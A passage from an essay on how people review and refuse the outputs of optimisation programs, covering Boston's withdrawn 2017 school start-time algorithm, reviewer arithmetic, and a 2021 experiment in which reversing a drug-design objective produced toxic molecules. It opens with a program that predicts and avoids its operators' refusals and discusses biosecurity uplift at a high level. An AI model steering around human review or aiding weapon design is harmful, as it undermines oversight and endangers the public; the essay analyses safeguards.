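Like the user-modelling tool that worried Armstrong, but on a much smaller scale, the new program predicts what its operators will refuse and avoids requesting it. This is sensible for cardboard boxes, where the worst result is some wasted space, but it makes a drop in refusals weak evidence that the answers have improved.

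### Three schools and twelve buses

Alibaba's packers could reject computed answers one box at a time, but in December 2017 Boston families had to react to a single answer that covered the whole city.

Boston's 125 public schools started at roughly 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30 so that the same buses could serve several schools. According to *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017), 73 per cent of secondary students started at or before 8, which paediatricians consider too early for teenagers. A third of elementary students didn't get out until 4:10, and some walked home in the dark. In a district survey, parents and staff most often preferred a start between 8 and 8:30.

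A small example shows why the district couldn't simply give everyone that time. Suppose a high school and two elementary schools, A and B, each need 12 buses. The high school starts at 7:30, A at 8:30 and B at 9:30, so 12 buses can serve all three. If all three started at 8:30, the district would need 36. With only 12 buses, every school needs its own time, and if the high school gives up 7:30, an elementary school has to take it. Four timetables remain. (A school that starts at 9:30 finishes after 4.)

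| High school | School A | School B | Elementary school finishing after 4 | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8:30 | 7:30 | 9:30 | B | 1 hour |
| 8:30 | 9:30 | 7:30 | A | 2 hours |
| 9:30 | 7:30 | 8:30 | None | 2 hours |
| 9:30 | 8:30 | 7:30 | None | 2 hours |

The last two timetables score the same if the objective counts only buses, later starts for teenagers and earlier finishes for small children. In one, schools A and B both start an hour earlier, and in the other, A keeps its time and B starts two hours earlier. The specification lets the solver return either, although B's families would care a great deal which.

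### How the program set the times

Three start times and 125 schools allow about 4 × 10⁵⁹ timetables, and the cost of each depends on bus routes that are also hard to work out. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won the district's competition to improve its bus routes and realign its start times. The team's leaders describe the problem in *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019), a working paper for a study that the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published that year.

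The routing part of their method assigns students to stops, joins the stops into routes and assigns buses to the routes. Repeating all of this for every timetable would take far too long, so the part that chooses start times relies on an estimate built from pairs of schools. In outline, it looks for start times t₁ to t₁₂₅ that

minimise Σ c(i, tᵢ, j, tⱼ) + Σ w(i, tᵢ)

The first sum runs over all pairs of schools. Each c estimates the cost of serving schools i and j at their respective start times, which is low if a bus can finish one school's run in time to begin the other's. The second sum adds a penalty w for each school's own start time, for example if a high school starts before 8. The search repeatedly changes the times of some schools and keeps the changes that lower the total.

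The program can calculate the first sum from maps and addresses, but people have to choose the penalties in the second because bus data can't determine how many dollars an hour of a teenager's sleep is worth.

Boston's School Committee wanted later starts for secondary schools, earlier finishes for elementary schools and priority for medically fragile students. It also wanted to correct inequities in the old timetable. According to Ito, in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, the MIT team tried to achieve all this without increasing the budget. On 6 December the committee voted unanimously for the new policy. On the measures that officials cited, the new timetable did well:

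| Share of students | Old timetable | New timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Secondary students starting after 8 a.m. | 27% | over 94% |
| Elementary students finishing after 4 p.m. | 33% | 15% |
| White elementary students starting before 8 a.m. | 10% | just under half |
| Latino elementary students starting before 8 a.m. | 27% | just under half |
| Black elementary students starting before 8 a.m. | 31% | just under half |

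The figures by race come from GBH's *Parents demand district ditch early classes for elementary students* (2017), in which the superintendent, Tommy Chang, defends the new timetable as fairer than the old one.

### Sixteen days

The new timetable would have changed the hours of 105 schools, 84 per cent of the total. It would have shifted the schedules of seventeen elementary schools by two hours or more. Boston magazine's *Boston Public Schools Won't Change Start Times in 2018* reports that some small children would have started at 7:15 and finished at 1:15.

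About 200 opponents of Boston's new school start times went to a committee meeting, and nearly 9,000 people signed a petition. One father told the television station WHDH that a 2 o'clock finish would make it very hard for his wife to go back to work, according to *Boston schools cancel new start times amid pushback*. In *BPS reschedules start times, parents push back* (2017), a parent whose children already ate lunch before 11 asked WBUR whether they would now eat by 10. A mother at the meeting told officials, "Your algorithm does not value our kids", according to a news report reproduced by the parents' group QUEST.

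Chang paused the plan on 15 December but still called it sound. He withdrew it on 22 December, 16 days after the vote. In a letter that the Dorchester Reporter printed in *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, he wrote that the changes had disrupted family schedules more than the district intended.

The district had consulted people. Mission Hill Gazette's *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community* (2018) reports that officials cited 17 meetings over 18 months, though parents considered the outreach underwhelming. But most of the anger came after families could look up their own school's new start time. People can agree to "later starts for teenagers and no extra cost" without realising that it means a six-year-old will be waiting at a bus stop before 7. Similarly, Dantzig's doctor had no reason to mention a limit on salt until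 he heard about the bouillon cubes.

### What the model left out and what families weighed differently

Some objections were about things missing from the specification. Ito writes that the team could have added constraints to prevent extreme cases, such as schools that finished at 1:30. Michelle Wu, then president of the city council, wanted a rule that no school's time could change by more than an hour from one year to the next.

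The district also left out the cost of childcare, since its budget included buses but not what families spend when school finishes early. *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* quotes a parent who said after-school care for two children at one YMCA already cost more than $700 a month, before the extra hours. That is a third of the income of a family of four at the poverty line. Some of the district's expected savings would therefore have come from parents.

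Other objections concerned factors the team had included but families valued differently. Everyone knew that later starts for high schools meant earlier starts for elementary schools, but they disagreed about what trade-off was acceptable, and more information could not have settled that disagreement.

The argument about race involved both kinds of objection. By one measure, the new timetable removed an unfairness, since each racial group would have the same share of early starts. But every group would have more of them, including black children, whose share would rise from 31 per cent to just under half. The Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, called the plan "shameful". It argued that parents of colour more often have low-wage jobs with fixed hours, so the same early finish would be harder for them to manage. The measure did not account for this difference.

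Adding a missing constraint can also raise the question of values again. In the example with three schools, Wu's one-hour rule would allow only the first timetable, in which B still finishes after 4. Families at A and B would probably disagree about whether the rule was an improvement.

Joi Ito, who directed MIT's Media Lab, changed his mind about the case. He had co-signed a newspaper article, published the day Chang gave in, that blamed officials for what they had asked the algorithm to do. Later the MIT team showed him a photograph of the protesters. Nearly all were white, while white families made up only about 15 per cent of the school population. He came to think that a privileged minority had stopped a plan that was better for most people, and that families would have accepted it if they had understood its aims.

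The photograph is good evidence about who came to protest, but the NAACP's letter shows that the opposition was broader than the crowd. Nobody tested Ito's claim that people would have accepted the plan if they had understood it. A journalist at the *Boston Globe* later published a simulation that let readers change the weight given to cost, health and parents' preferences, and Ito wished the district had offered one from the start. Such a simulation might have persuaded some families, but it might also have helped others argue for different weights.

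The withdrawal also had drawbacks, because it left in place the old timetable, which hardly anyone in Boston had defended on its merits. Most teenagers would still start early, and black children would remain three times as likely as white children to start before 8. The teachers' union welcomed the decision but called it difficult news for schools that finished after 4 and for families who had looked forward to later high school starts.

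### Bus routes in Boston and Louisville

Boston kept the same team's bus-routing program. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* reports that the district used the program two years in a row and that it cut the bus fleet by 7 per cent in the summer of 2017. According to K-12 Dive, the team kept working for the district after the district shelved the new start times.

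A new route may move a child's stop or lengthen the ride, but school hours stay the same, so parents don't have to change their working hours. Families' main concerns about buses are also easier to write as constraints, such as a maximum walk to the stop. The district can correct a bad route individually, but changing one school's start time affects the other schools that share its buses.

Bus routing can still do harm. *Don't throw technology at it* (Hurst, 2023) recounts how, in 2023, the school district of Louisville, Kentucky, was short of drivers and paid a company called AlphaRoute $265,000 for new routes. The number of routes fell from 730 to 600, so if the stops stayed the same, each route covered 22 per cent more of them on average. The Associated Press called the first day of school a "logistical meltdown".

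*AI bus route fail* (2023) doubts that AI was to blame, because such a large cut was bound to cause trouble however well a program drew the routes. The post also argues that the choice of what to optimise usually matters more than the method. Louisville's families had as much reason to complain as Boston's. But Boston's families objected to a list of times about nine months before any child would have had to get up earlier, while in Louisville the faults became obvious when children were already on the buses.

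### When a person is a safeguard

These cases suggest that people are likely to stop a bad answer when they can see what is wrong with it, have time to act, are allowed to refuse, and bear the result themselves. This assumes that they want to prevent harm. Dantzig met all four conditions at his dinner table. An Alibaba packer can see that the fourth book doesn't fit, and she is allowed to take another box. Boston's families had no formal right to refuse, but they had months to protest and a city council that could threaten the district's budget.

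Bearing the result is less straightforward than the other three, because people harmed by an answer examine it closely but are also partial. Boston's parents had a strong reason to find faults in their own school's hours and very little reason to speak up for a teenager across town who would have slept longer. WBUR reported that many high school students and their parents celebrated the new times online, but Ito suspects that satisfied families were mostly less attentive.

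Laboratory evidence on human review is discouraging. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI system did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone. Combining them tended to improve results when people were better at the task than the AI, and to worsen results when the AI was better. The experiments predate mid-2023, so their AI systems were much weaker than those of 2026.

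Some arithmetic explains why a better program can make the same reviewer less useful. Suppose a share p of a program's answers are faulty. A reviewer catches and corrects a share c of the faulty answers, and spoils a share s of the good ones by changing them needlessly. After the review, the share of faulty answers is

p(1 − c) + (1 − p)s

If the reviewer catches 60 per cent of the faults and spoils 1 per cent of the good answers, the results are as follows:

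| Faulty before review | Faulty after review |
|---|---|
| 20% | 8.8% |
| 2% | 1.8% |
| 0.2% | 1.1% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in all three rows, but she removes more than half of the faults with the worst program and makes them five times as common with the best one. In practice she would probably also catch a smaller share of the faults in the last row, because it is hard to stay alert for a fault that occurs once in 500 answers.

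This calculation treats all faults alike, which is reasonable for cardboard boxes but not for the plans of a very powerful solver. In the last row, review is still worthwhile if missing a fault does more than about eight times as much harm as spoiling a good answer. People who propose human review of powerful AI mostly have rare and disastrous faults in mind, so they can accept a reviewer who makes ordinary answers slightly worse, provided the reviewer catches the disastrous faults. An average over everyday tasks is poor evidence of whether a reviewer will do that.

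### Choosing which answers people see

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, also cite evidence that algorithmic assistants repeatedly fail to improve human decisions. They attribute part of the problem to designers who focus on accurate predictions and don't model how a recommendation affects the person receiving it. Sun and colleagues' packing program does model that effect.

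Another approach is to send people only the answers they are likely to improve. In a project Imdahl describes, planners reviewed a program's recommended orders and changed only 3.5 per cent of them. She and her colleagues built a second program to predict which orders a planner would improve, and it let more than 70 per cent of the orders through without review. The planners changed 5.9 per cent of the rest, and 47 per cent of those changes were improvements, or about 28 for every 1,000 orders they reviewed.

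Even with this filter, fewer than half of the changes were improvements. That count doesn't show whether the review was worthwhile, since one order that keeps a factory running could make up for many small mistakes. The filter can also learn only from past cases, such as those showing that planners are good at spotting a certain supplier's delays. It can't recognise a kind of fault that no planner has yet corrected, so the first example may go through without a planner reading it.

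People seem to do best where they have information that the program lacks. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, which summarises research at a large retailer, reports that managers improved forecasts by selectively overriding a model when there was little past data or the situation was unusually uncertain. Their overrides could make forecasts worse when they were under pressure from other people or had incentives that conflicted with accuracy. Similarly, one packer may reject a computed answer because he knows that a coat will squash, and another because he is tired of working out how to fit everything in, but a manager under pressure may also have reasons to prefer a wrong answer.

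In 2026, Amazon and its warehouse managers were in dispute over whether managers could refuse a program's staffing instructions. The program, which Amazon was testing, rechecks warehouse staffing every few minutes and tells managers which workers to move to busier areas. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don't like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026), citing internal documents seen by *Business Insider*, reports that managers were overriding, disabling or avoiding the program, and that Amazon planned stricter enforcement. According to BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, the constant overrides seemed to keep the program from working properly.

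Neither report establishes whether the managers had information that the program lacked. Stricter enforcement would show how well the program works when people follow it, but it would also stop managers from refusing instructions they can see are wrong. The instructions change every few minutes, so managers already have little time to check them. Amazon could find out more by copying Alibaba's method and letting managers override the program only on randomly chosen shifts. It could then compare the results before deciding whether to rely on the managers or the program.

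## A drug-design program given a harmful objective

Alibaba's packers and Boston's families rejected computed answers because they disliked the results. Someone who wants a harmful result has no reason to reject an answer that would produce it. In 2021 a small American company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, found out how easily such a person could use its drug-design software.

A Swiss government institute that works on protection against chemical and biological weapons had asked the company to give a talk on how people might misuse its technology, which the researchers had never thought about. Their program proposed new molecules and scored them with models that predicted their effects on the body. Normally a molecule gained points for a useful effect and lost points for predicted toxicity. For the talk, they changed the objective so that toxicity earned points instead. In less than six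 hours the program produced about 40,000 molecules that scored above their threshold. Some were known chemical weapons and others were new.

The results appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022, without the details of the method. Fabio Urbina, who led the work, said in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* that the run "wasn't any different from something we had done before".

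### The same program with a different request

The van's route planner is just as easy to reverse. If the author asks for the largest total instead of the smallest, the same solver with the same five roads returns 1–3–2–4, which takes 15 minutes. A dispatcher might want that route in order to delay the driver, but the solver has no aim of its own with either objective.

The program produced toxic molecules because the researchers had asked for them, whereas Dantzig's vinegar and AlphaEvolve's impossible functions came from accidental faults in a specification or a test. Repairing the specification would therefore not stop a malicious author, and would only give them a better answer. A more accurate toxicity model would help chemists discard dangerous drugs earlier, but it would also make a search for toxic molecules more accurate.

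Drexler's knowledge metering would not have prevented this either. The scoring models contained some narrow knowledge of how molecules affect the body, but nothing about people, laws or war. Removing that narrow knowledge would have made the program useless for designing safe drugs, since it had to predict toxicity to avoid it.

A provider also could not simply forbid searches for toxic molecules. In Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions*, Chris Bassil, a medical student researching cancer drugs, points out that some chemotherapy drugs derive from a gas that armies used in the First World War. Chemotherapy is meant to kill cells, so an honest cancer researcher may want a program to look for molecules that do.

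### What the list did not show

Nobody made any of the new molecules or checked whether a chemist could make them. Bassil argues that designing a molecule is only one step in a long process, with obstacles that include raw materials and manufacturing. These obstacles partly explain why AI has not yet produced miracle drugs, and he expects them to hinder poisoners too, at least in the near term.

The predictions may also be wrong. According to *a primer on why computational predictive toxicology is hard*, machine learning has made much less progress in toxicology than in many other areas of biology. Suppose one proposed molecule in 100 has the property that a search rewards, and the scoring model correctly judges 95 per cent of the molecules that have it and 95 per cent of those that don't. Out of 10,000 proposals, it would select 95 of the 100 molecules with the property and 495 of the 9,900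 without it, so only about one selected molecule in six would have the property. Goodhart's law also hinders malicious users, because their searches find molecules that the model wrongly rates highly.

This is only partly reassuring, because one in six of 40,000 is still more than 6,000. The list also included known weapons that were not in the model's training data, which suggests that the model had learned something real. The experiment is good evidence that the program would not have prevented someone from using it to look for weapons, though it is weak evidence that anyone could make a weapon from the list.

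### Novices in a laboratory

If a program will supply harmful designs, much of the risk depends on how hard they are to carry out. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied a related question in a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people from the Boston area with hardly any laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

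Everyone could use the internet. A random half could also use the leading language models of the time, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks:

| | Participants | Completed all three | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet and language models | 77 | 4 | 5.2% |
| Internet only | 76 | 5 | 6.6% |

Such a small difference could easily be due to chance. Two more successes among the people with language models would have reversed it. When planning the trial, the researchers had assumed success rates of 40.4 per cent with the models and 18.8 per cent without. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the large benefit they had assumed than against a moderate one.

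Other measures suggest that the models helped a little. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a novice with language models would be 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical task as one without them, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 per cent of novices could complete a task without the models, about 28 per cent could complete it with them, though the figure could plausibly be as low as 15 or as high as 52 per cent. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so the estimate should be treated with caution. But people with the models also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

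Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because laboratory skills are easier to show than to describe. The models also often made mistakes about which materials to use, and a novice may not know enough to notice them.

### From novices to experts

The trial tested advice from language models, which can explain a procedure, or look at a photograph and suggest what went wrong. A solver such as a molecule generator returns only a structure, so a novice who had nothing else would get even less practical help than the people in the trial.

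But a novice is unlikely to use such a program. Rewriting its objective takes some knowledge of chemistry and programming, and someone who has that may already be able to do much of the laboratory work. The trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts get more out of language models because they ask better questions and can recognise a wrong answer. The difficulty of the laboratory work probably protects the public best against people who could not have written the specification.

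A real offender's task could be harder or easier than the one in the trial. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which an offender would have to obtain. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Newer systems outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. The models in the trial also did well on such questions, and the people using them still mostly failed, so the newer systems' performance is less alarming than it sounds.

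Automation could change more than better advice would. At a 2026 London conference on destroying chemical weapons, an American defence official, Cassandra Simmons-Brown, named automated chemistry among the technologies "rapidly lowering traditional barriers" to acquiring and using them (*International Experts Convene In London To Tackle Evolving Chemical Weapons Threats*, St Kitts Nevis Observer). This is her judgement, not a measurement, but the reasoning is sound. If a machine can do the work that most of Hong's novices failed at, their failure is weak evidence of what a novice with the machine could do.

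### Refusal by the provider

A solver without a world model cannot recognise a harmful request, so it cannot refuse one. People have to do this instead, and the program's provider is the first who can.

The International AI Safety Report (2026), written by more than 100 experts, notes that several developers of language models strengthened their safeguards in 2025 after tests could not rule out that new models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

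The provider of a solver has a harder job, because the purpose of a problem may not be clear from its formal statement. The van's five driving times could equally be the prices of telephone links. Drexler wanted to remove labels and context to give the solver as little information as possible, but a provider would need that information to spot misuse. One remedy is to ask customers who they are and what the problem is for, and to keep their answers from the solver. Managed access of this kind is one of nine measures in a biosecurity plan by RAND (2026).

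A provider can restrict access to a program only while it controls that program. After the experiment, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals planned to restrict access to its own software, but it had no control over similar programs that others had already published.

### Refusal by the supplier

A design has no physical effect until someone makes it, which usually requires materials from a supplier. Checks on orders are most developed for synthetic DNA. Jason Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, says a supplier compares each order with sequences from known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

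Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, complains that this depends on goodwill. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it may win the sale. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking the US Congress to require screening. Leaders of DNA manufacturers also signed, according to one of the letter's organisers in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

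American policy has changed direction several times. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) recounts that the government issued voluntary guidance in 2010, later made screening a condition of federal funding, and withdrew that requirement in 2025. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a new policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main rules for life scientists with federal funding and their suppliers:

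- scientists may buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers
- suppliers must screen orders, verify customers and report suspicious orders
- new machines that make DNA inside a laboratory must not start a job until approved screening software has cleared it
- violations can cost an institution its federal funding for up to five years

The policy doesn't cover buyers without federal money. Two bills in Congress would extend screening beyond federally funded research, including a January 2026 Senate bill described in Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. But 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that he doubts the agency that has to write and test the standards will get enough money.

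National rules also cover only part of an international trade. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* reports that China has about 34 per cent of the world's DNA suppliers, and argues that the two governments should discuss screening in their talks on AI. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes similar efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. She thinks foreign suppliers may adopt American standards without a treaty, because they want to sell to American customers.

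None of these rules would apply to the molecules in the 2021 experiment. Software that compares genetic sequences cannot assess an order for a drug-like chemical, although an international treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, does ban chemical weapons.

### Refusal in the laboratory

The people in a laboratory see the work itself, so they may notice what a provider or supplier has missed. An American policy of July 2026 requires institutions that receive federal money for the life sciences to review all their proposed and current research in the field for certain serious risks. They must also name an official responsible for this and train their researchers every year, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*.

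*Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, a review of labs where software and robots run experiments, notes that people were at the centre of research until recently. Every legitimate laboratory had a safety officer, and researchers were responsible for their own and their colleagues' safety. Automation removes some of the people who might have asked what an experiment was for. Unless its owners add a check, an automated laboratory will carry out whatever harmful procedure the solver designs.

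Each of the three refusals is imperfect, but together they can stop most harmful projects. If the provider, supplier and laboratory each miss one harmful project in five, and their mistakes are independent, only 0.8 per cent of projects get past all three. Someone who runs their own copy of the program avoids the provider's check, which raises the figure to 4 per cent. A government that controls its own software, suppliers and laboratories faces none of the checks. RAND similarly concludes that cutting off materials and information may stop a lone individual, whereas well-funded groups and states are more likely to respond to the cost of an attack or the risk of getting caught.

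### An obedient solver

The 2021 experiment supports the claim that a solver without aims will not initiate harm. The program stopped when it had produced its list, and the researchers didn't have to contain it. Bassil concludes, reassuringly, that "AI can offer new poisons, but we decide how to use them."

But "we" includes people who want to use them. A reader of Bassil's essay replied that the real concern is how easily others can adapt a model that researchers built for good purposes. The solver's lack of aims doesn't prevent this, since anyone who can write the problem can use it.

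How much this matters depends on how many people can write the specification. Suppose 1,000 specialists can, one in ten of them could carry out the solver's answer, and one person in 100,000 wants to cause a disaster. The expected number of people both willing and able is 0.001. Now suppose a language model writes specifications for ten million users, and one in 1,000 of them could carry out the answer. The expected number rises a hundredfold to 0.1, even though the solver is the same and the average user is much less capable.

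The language model in this example could also reduce the danger, because it has a world model and may recognise what a request is for. Its developers can train it to refuse harmful requests and can let people use the solver only through it. Safety would then depend partly on the judgement of a system that knows a great deal about people, and a solver without a world model was meant to replace that kind of system.
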